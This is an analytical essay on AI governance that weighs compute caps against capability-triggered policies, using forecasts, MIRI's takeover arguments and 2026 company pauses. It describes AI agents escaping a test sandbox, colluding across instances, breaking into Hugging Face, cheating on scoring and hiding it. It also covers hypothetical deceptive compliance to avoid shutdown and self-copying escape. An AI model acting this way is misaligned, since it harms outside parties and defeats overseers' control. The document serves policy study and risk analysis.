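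The respondents largely agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (average 1.20). They were close to neutral on whether any thresholds should use compute (0.28), and disagreed more about this than about any other statement. They were more favourable to using compute to select systems for closer examination (0.68). Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defends that use, partly because a developer who cut compute to escape scrutiny would probably end up with a less capable model.

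Respondents were much more enthusiastic about thresholds based on abilities (1.13), but they also agreed that weaknesses in existing tests make such thresholds hard to set (1.21) and that experts have no agreed account of how the harm would happen (1.06). Their doubts about compute count against MIRI's cap, although MIRI shares them and chose a very low number partly for that reason. The survey doesn't show whether a low enough number resolves those doubts, because Schuett and colleagues asked mainly about thresholds that trigger checks and safeguards, not about where the danger threshold lies.

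Forecasts of when AI will match human professionals come closer to that question, and they differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a standing panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, and a system could be dangerous without meeting it. These dates are still very far from what AI company leaders expect, a gap that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found when they analysed the panel's forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. About half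 of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also been unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a group of individual forecasters. In 2025 nearly all of those who changed their forecasts moved AGI later, and between January and April 2026 all of them moved it sooner. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, concluded that none were especially reliable.

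Researchers can check shorter-term forecasts, and many have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* in 2026, recent results already suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much faster progress, predicting a score of at least 60%, but a government consulting the panel would not have known whom to believe. Relying on the subject experts may not help. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022.

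Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that median predictions for 2025 were right or fairly close on four benchmarks, including RE-Bench. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. A system trying to take control would probably need those skills.

### A steady index

Overall progress looks more regular than progress on single tests. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has recently risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, close to what the 2025 trend would have predicted. This is evidence against the idea that AI progress is unpredictable, and it makes an enormous leap in general ability from one year's models to the next look less likely.

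But the rate has changed before. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than earlier, so anyone extending the older trend would have predicted scores that were much too low.

A larger problem is that nobody knows which score on the index corresponds to the danger threshold. Engineers can say what load will break a bridge partly because they have broken many beams in tests. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so researchers have no failures to calibrate the index against. The index is also an average, so it can rise smoothly while one dangerous skill jumps. And it measures models under test conditions, which leave out how many copies are running, what they can access and what defences they face, though these would help decide the outcome in the real world.

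The models released so far provide some evidence, since none of them has taken control. The simplest explanation, which most people on both sides of the debate accept, is that they were all below the danger threshold. The evidence gets weaker as models get more capable, because a model that could have taken control but had no goal that called for it would not have done so either.

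## Would crossing the danger threshold be irreversible?

A takeover is permanent by definition, but a system could cross the danger threshold without taking control. Its developer might still notice, switch it off and delete it. Whether humans could undo the crossing depends on what happens before the system acts.

People often confuse whether crossing the threshold would be irreversible with whether the step from harmless systems to dangerous ones would be sudden, but these are separate questions. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity within minutes, and most had it back within days. Hunters took decades to wipe out the passenger pigeon, and people could see it happening, but the extinction is permanent.

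### The gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the central difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Adler, a former OpenAI employee, quotes the passage in a review with the same title. Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the system would succeed at either if it tried. Engineers can test their safety methods only before the gap, which is why MIRI speaks of a "first critical try". Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand. A space agency can send another lander after a crash, but there would be no second attempt if an AI system killed everyone.

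MIRI distrusts good behaviour in tests because it expects a system with a long-term goal to tend to treat anything that could stop it as an obstacle, including being shut down or retrained to pursue something else, much as the chess program Stockfish works around whatever its opponent does. This requires only a goal and enough ability to plan, not a survival instinct. While the system is weak, resistance would lead its developers to retrain it, so compliance serves the goal best until the system is strong enough to win. MIRI adds that developers can make things worse by rejecting models whose reasoning looks dangerous, since this may leave them with models whose dangerous reasoning they can't see.

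The argument assumes that the system judges its own chances well. A system that overestimated its strength would act too early, fail and give itself away. Systems that are nearly strong enough will probably exist before systems that are, so some premature attempts seem likely. MIRI partly agrees, saying that the first systems to try deceiving their testers do it badly and that some observers wrongly conclude that deception is no threat. Both sides can expect clumsy early attempts but disagree about what people will learn from them.

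Another reason to doubt that humans could recover is that an AI system could copy itself. A model is a file, so copies on outside computers would keep running after the developer switched off the original. Adler notes that Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, fully agrees that an AI system will probably escape at some point, spread like a virus and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could cause extinction.

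Hardware requirements make such an escape harder than it sounds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 of them, almost all of the 16-chip cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. An escaped copy of a large model would therefore need data-centre hardware that somebody owns and can turn off. But there are many thousands of such clusters, which a system that could earn or steal money could rent, and smaller models need far fewer chips.

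Developers might try to detect a misaligned system and shut it down before it could escape. Adler points out that the detection scheme would have to work the first time. He is torn, since it seems possible to add some safety this way, but he wouldn't want to bet on it when the stakes are so high.

### From harmless to decisive

If automated AI research moved as fast as Scher and colleagues fear, people would have little time to practise on dangerous but beatable systems. MIRI's main precedent is the board game Go, where it says AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. Another program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human play and surpassed every human player in three days.

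Go is an unusually favourable case. A program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine exactly who won each one. An AI researcher has to run experiments on a limited number of chips, wait for the results and work out what they mean. Nobody knows how much this would slow down an automated research programme.

Progress can jump without automated research, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They worry that the next such idea could arrive with little warning. But the transformer is better evidence that methods improve unevenly than that AI could suddenly go from harmless to decisive, because it didn't produce a dangerous system and developers spent years learning how to exploit it.

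### Losing control by degrees

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) asks why they expect such a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could defeat humanity. If ability rises smoothly, each generation differs only a little from the last, so developers could use current systems to make the next ones safer and then repeat the process.

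Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't strictly need a jump in ability. However smoothly AI improves, there will be a first system that would succeed if it tried to take over, and the consequences of a safety failure would change abruptly at that point. But Kraus's objection still matters, because a safety method that worked on one generation will probably work on a slightly stronger one unless something about the stronger system changes how it behaves. MIRI suggests that its behavior could change because it has a real chance of winning, which the weaker system didn't. That matters a great deal if the system plans around its chances but very little otherwise, so much of the dispute about irreversibility is over whether training produces systems that plan this way.

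Kraus also doubts that a misaligned system would win easily. Intelligence isn't the same as power, and the book's takeover story shows many points where better security would have stopped the system. Cheaper AI models could check its messages and memory for signs of malice. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and some might help humans resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

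Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the gradual view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the creation of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes cost lives. On their account, nobody would give a system control over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important jobs. A system with badly wrong goals would probably fail in those jobs, where it could do only limited damage. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on both before and after release. For the failures that still occur, they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover.

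If they are right, control would slip gradually, and people would see it happening. Companies would find out which systems misbehave, insurers and courts would make the companies pay, and legislators would respond to scandals. Kraus also expects visible disruptions, such as job losses, scams and perhaps terrorist attacks, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are unrealistic to imagine a world that has barely reacted by the time a superintelligence appears.

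Slow adoption protects people from systems that use only the access they are given, but it protects them less from a system that obtains access without permission, as happened in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which could use tools and take many steps on their own, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

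The dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, except the date Hugging Face ended the attack, which comes from Dubach's account of the incident.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs have reached the internet against OpenAI's rules; around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the security test and decide not to stop the test |
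| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents control an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and stops the test |
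| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own agents were probably behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack, the company knew an autonomous AI agent had carried it out but not whose agent it was. By then the agents had gained administrator-level access to a connected group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

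OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. A mistake in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries that agents had created, all of them small.

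The inquiry had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material, though they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked.

Someone who favours a low cap can point out that the first signs appeared about eight weeks before OpenAI understood them. Hugging Face had ended the attack a week before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Staff had looked into two alerts before the break-in and had let testing continue or restart. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know that agents were communicating, or why it mattered, though another team had seen such activity in May. The clean-up on 5 July was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different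 model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an internal service.

According to METR, the agents also achieved together what none could have done alone. A test of a single agent might therefore have missed the danger. This supports the earlier point that a system's power depends on how many copies are running and whether they can cooperate.

A gradualist can point out that nobody died and that humans undid most of the damage within weeks. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out two days after they reached its live systems, while they were still pursuing a trivial goal. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote that agents seemed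 motivated to deceive humans only rarely, although they tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer.

The agents misbehaved early, in pursuit of something small, and got caught, rather than behaving well until they had a chance to take control. This is some evidence that failures will show up while systems are still beatable, as Kraus and the Princeton authors expect. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because people learn only of the failures they detect. A patient system of the kind MIRI describes would leave no incident to report until it succeeded, so we can't infer from the break-in whether such systems are likely.

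OpenAI says its standard product instructions and software can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' actions. If so, ordinary users face much less risk than the incident suggests. But developers have to test models without some safeguards to learn what they can do, and the company has its most capable models before anyone else can use them. A cap on training would apply at that stage, whereas rules about releasing products would come too late.

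### Do failures serve as warnings?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for a frightening incident is a poor strategy. Engineers learn from a disaster when they understand their machine well enough to find the cause. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to details such as damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it, and compare them to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was poisoning them.

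The Hugging Face case falls somewhere between these comparisons. OpenAI named several contributing causes, including the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. It can fix its tests and restrict what agents can reach. But these causes don't explain why training produced models that would break into another company to pass a test. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged AI companies to investigate what drove the worst incidents and how training produced it. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

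Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a limited AI disaster, because the system that caused it would be much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed better AI to defend against the next one. They say that COVID-19 didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq, which officials already favoured and used the September 11 attacks to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a smaller AI disaster might help bring about a ban if its supporters are ready.

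Kraus replies that the claim that humanity responds badly to shocks "would require its own book to adequately assess". The essay that makes this claim also includes a counterexample: American aviation authorities investigate every crash and have made fatal accidents extremely rare. But crashes are unmistakable, and investigators can usually find their causes and then require airlines to act. AI incidents have few of these advantages so far. A clear shock can also lead governments to speed up. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and within a year Congress passed a law to fund scientific education so that the United States could compete. An alarming demonstration of AI by a rival country might have a similar effect.

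Early failures therefore seem likely to teach developers something about security and testing. They are much less certain to lead governments to halt training everywhere, which a policy of waiting for warning signs would require if the signs were bad enough.

### Permanence and speed

The case for a low cap needs irreversibility, since governments could otherwise lower a cap that turned out to be too high.

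The case for a cap depends on people being unable to stop in time once signs of danger appear, whether or not the transition is sudden. Whether they can stop depends on how long they have between the first signs and the point of no return, compared with how long they need to understand the signs, agree on a response and carry it out. OpenAI took eight weeks to understand signs inside its own company, though it acted within days once it did. Governments would have to act together, and even the year or two that MIRI allowed for its treaty would be unusually fast for such a negotiation. Governments that began negotiating when they saw automated research start would be too late if it led to a decisive system within six months, but they would have time to respond if that took ten years and the signs were clear.

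To defeat the case for a low cap, a gradualist has to show that progress is gradual, that institutions can respond faster than the danger grows, and that the signs of danger won't be hidden. A supporter of the cap has to show more than that takeover would be permanent, because people can accept that and still expect years of usable warning.

Suddenness matters more for the level of the cap. If models improve in small steps, a government can allow training closer to the suspected danger threshold. If one new method could add two years of progress at once, the cap has to be low enough that such a jump would not cross the threshold.

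A slow loss of control could also be permanent, and a cap on training would do little to prevent it. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors had done so. Each handover would be easy to reverse at the time, but eventually few people would remember how to do the work, and no government could switch the systems off without wrecking its economy. MIRI's draft would let owners keep running their existing models, so much of this could happen under the cap. Preventing it would require limits on how people use AI as well as on how they train it.

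## What do policies that act only when danger appears assume?

Conditional policies, which compete with a low cap, set capability thresholds, which are specified abilities that oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop once a model has them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay releasing or even developing models if needed to ensure this. In his example, the developer of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to ensure that customers could not easily get that help.

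By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would adopt similar ones.

### How companies choose the thresholds

Developers base their thresholds on a model's abilities as a compromise between compute and risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, explains the reasoning. A limit on training compute can catch harmless large models and miss harmful small ones. A limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct rule. Aviation regulators can set one because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no such data or understanding. Abilities are closer to the danger than compute is, and easier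 to measure than risk.

Karnofsky proposes six capability thresholds, which he calls tripwires. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for non-experts and one for government programmes. Two concern hacking, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. To qualify, an ability must pose a real chance of enormous damage, such as a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, even after people have begun to defend themselves. Skill at fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their detection after the first losses.

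None of the six is the ability to take control from humans. A conditional policy needs only a recognisable ability that appears before the danger threshold, and automated AI research is the obvious candidate.

Such a policy also needs safeguards that work. Karnofsky wants developers to have a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter attempts by misaligned systems to gain power, ideally one that most alignment researchers would accept. He says the science behind such a plan is young and nobody knows when it will be reliable. If a model reached the threshold before the science was ready, a developer that kept its word would have to stop for an unknown time, perhaps many years. The policy would then have the same effect as a cap, but later and at a higher level of ability.

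### The case for waiting

The main attraction of a conditional policy is that people keep getting useful models until someone finds a specific reason to stop. A cap blocks those models from the day it takes effect, even if the danger turns out to be decades away. Karnofsky wants safeguards to prevent enough expected damage to outweigh their drawbacks, including delays to useful applications, and he calls this a high bar.

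Supporters of these policies also want to judge models after training, because people learn more from testing a real model than from guessing beforehand. They point out that choosing a number for a cap already means judging which models are too risky, with less evidence. Proponents of a cap reply that nobody has a clear criterion for too much risk. They think governments should therefore ban very large models until a regulator exists that can judge them, especially as treaties take years to negotiate.

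A conditional rule may also be easier to agree on. Some of the disagreement about slowing AI comes from different predictions, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Someone who expects AI never to automate research expects to give up nothing by agreeing to slow down if it does, while someone who expects it next year gets a rule they think will soon take effect. But some people will have agreed only because they expected the condition never to be met, and they may look for a way out if it is.

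Developers also learn from each generation of models. Karnofsky argues that since companies didn't wait for thorough analysis before training larger models, they shouldn't wait for it before committing to safeguards. They can write rough thresholds now and improve the thresholds, tests and safeguards with use. Under a cap, researchers would have to learn mainly from older models, whose failures may differ from those of stronger ones.

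The case for acting only when danger appears is more convincing for misuse than for takeover. A model that helps a person build a weapon has no need to hide what it is doing, and the person can do the physical work it can't. Testers can check for that ability fairly directly. A misaligned system might have to succeed without human help while concealing its plans. It could therefore need greater abilities than a model that helps build weapons, but it would also have a reason to hide them from testers.

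### Three assumptions

A conditional policy protects people from takeover only if three things are true:

1. A recognisable sign comes before the danger.
2. Someone measures it early enough to act.
3. The promised stop then happens.

These policies depend on an early sign of danger, which is easy to overlook because the abilities they name are so plausible. Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, to keep speculation out of his list. But a system might become dangerous through an ability that no human has, or many copies might combine modest abilities, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Automated AI research is a safer sign to rely on than most because a company would see it in its own daily work, though it might leave little time to act.

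Karnofsky writes that companies mostly used easy tests in 2024. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes might be dangerous or harmless. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If the model succeeded, developers should act on the assumption that it might have crossed the threshold. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

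Even perfect tests prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. Karnofsky's paper leaves out enforcement, but events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether developers will stop when tests show danger.

### Who stopped in 2026, and why

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

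The argument for this exception is reasonable. If a careful company stops while a careless rival continues, the rival may build the same dangerous system a few months later, and the careful company will have lost its influence over how that happens. But the leading companies are often close to one another, so the exception could apply when a pledge would matter most. The exception also shows that a company can rewrite its own rule before the rule restricts it.

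OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. Axios reported the pause along with OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules after the attack. In September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. By either account, OpenAI was reacting to something its systems had already done, not to a test showing that a model had reached a stated threshold. The company later presented the September pause as its own decision and mentioned no rule that had required it.

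Anthropic then postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

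Outsiders have trouble checking such a delay. A sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. He still believes the company postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock-market listing mentions a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing new products that autumn.

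These cases are evidence that some developers will give up ground to competitors for safety, but weaker evidence that developers will keep a promise to stop. In each case, managers decided at the time whether to stop, which work to stop and when to resume. A rule written beforehand is meant to settle those questions before money and competition influence the answers. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic planned a six-week delay, but a company that could not make its model safe might have to stop for years.

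### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

In late November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed stronger rules than their companies had followed until then. OpenAI published the first proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss that scaling laws forecast.

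Pachocki published some of the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI measures on its own computer code. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models showed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results.

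He stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a problem for any policy whose thresholds are named abilities, including OpenAI's. If the company's chief scientist can't say what its next models will be able to do, it may have set thresholds for the wrong abilities.

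Pachocki proposes a limit that doesn't depend on predicting particular abilities. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. This might require, for example, a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pre-training as early as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep pace.

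This is close to a cap with a condition for raising it. Unlike a cap on compute, a perplexity limit wouldn't have to fall each year to keep out the same models, because better algorithms lower perplexity as well. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is better than compute alone for this reason, though he isn't sure it is the right measure. Developers could also track perplexity during a training run and stop at the limit.

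Pachocki describes several drawbacks himself. Companies test their models on different text, so their perplexity figures aren't directly comparable. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could obey the limit and still build a far stronger system. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity that a model could reach, and near that floor a small improvement could bring a large leap in ability, so an agreed limit would be least reliable at the levels where it mattered most. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

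### Altman and Brockman's limits relative to people

Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They propose as principles that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models, which has become harder as models have grown more capable.

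Altman and Brockman write that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This brings them closer to MIRI than OpenAI's commercial position might suggest. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future.

But Altman and Brockman are asking how far AI should exceed human intelligence, whereas MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether for the foreseeable future. They also give no figure and name no body that would enforce the limits. Altman calls the plan "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman reasonably cite the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for shared standards, which also suggests that they don't expect companies to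 keep making such sacrifices alone.

### Amodei's law and the waiting period

On the same day as Altman and Brockman, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he had called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

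The law would require frontier companies to assess risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the last part of the plan, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that reached them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute but suggests no values for the thresholds.

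He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make its successors more capable, but could use it for safety work immediately. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Two analyses suggest that such a wait wouldn't delay dangerous systems by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation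 of AI research by about two months. He expected Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Both analyses used models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

Still, a delay of a few months could be useful if companies and governments had a plan for it. People would have more time between the first sign of automated research and whatever followed, and they could test the new model before it changed anything else. But a delay only slows progress, so companies could still reach any level of ability. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, returns to the image of driving in fog near a cliff, and says that Amodei would slow the car from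 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

In Amodei's plan, evidence about a model triggers a stop in development. Lifland instead wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to agree on an international slowdown with China. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

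Other critics doubt that Anthropic would support the law Amodei describes. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have done none of what the essay proposes. According to the site, that bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicts the company will keep opposing strong legislation, though he says he would love to be wrong.

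Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the outline but asks how anyone would make the tests and risk reports hard to evade. He finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it couldn't build AI safely, or why it would then stop. Amodei wants a law because, he says, nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. A law with real thresholds would be a better guarantee than a promise, but legislators would first have to agree on the thresholds, and regulators would have to enforce them against companies with a lot of money at stake.

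### A threshold for automated research

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and their co-authors suggested how a conditional rule for automated research might work. They were responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress found some evidence that companies were getting closer to full automation, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

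Under this plan, analysts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, developing new applications, or doing research to make models safer and society more resilient. The company might therefore keep using all its chips, and general innovation might not slow. AI progress could still be much faster than it is now.

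This design reduces what companies lose by stopping, which makes them more likely to do it. It is also quite permissive, because it relies on incentives and leaves others to work out the thresholds. Most of the report's 23 recommendations concern preparation, such as better information for the government and technology for verifying what chips are doing. Fist and colleagues chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared. These measures are sensible if it is unclear whether automated research will be dangerous, but they would do little to stop a company that crossed a danger threshold next year.

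### Where the two approaches overlap

The November proposals make it harder to separate supporters of limits from supporters of tests. Pachocki's perplexity limit would hold until developers met a condition, and Altman and Brockman would require proof of adequate safeguards before developers continued. MIRI's draft treaty is also partly conditional, since the agency can halt runs in the monitored band below the treaty's cap. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines both approaches. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

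A remaining disagreement is what to do when the evidence is unclear. The older company policies let a developer continue unless tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, while a cap keeps everyone below the limit unless someone can justify raising it. OpenAI's proposals would move the burden of proof to the developer, but only once AI reaches the first limit.

The advocates also set that first limit at very different levels. MIRI's cap is far below existing systems, while Pachocki proposes a line that developers have not yet crossed.

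## Can the danger be measured in time?

A conditional policy works only if someone discovers a dangerous ability while there is still time to respond. Supporters of a low cap doubt that this will happen reliably, and much of their disagreement with supporters of conditional policies is about this factual question. Both sides can now cite evidence from 2026, when developers and outside testers had to judge several models that were near the limits of their tests or the thresholds in company policies.

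### What a failed test means

In a typical evaluation, testers give a trained model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and record whether it succeeds. Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success proves the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to draw it out. Evaluations therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, and nobody has a method for getting an upper bound from them.

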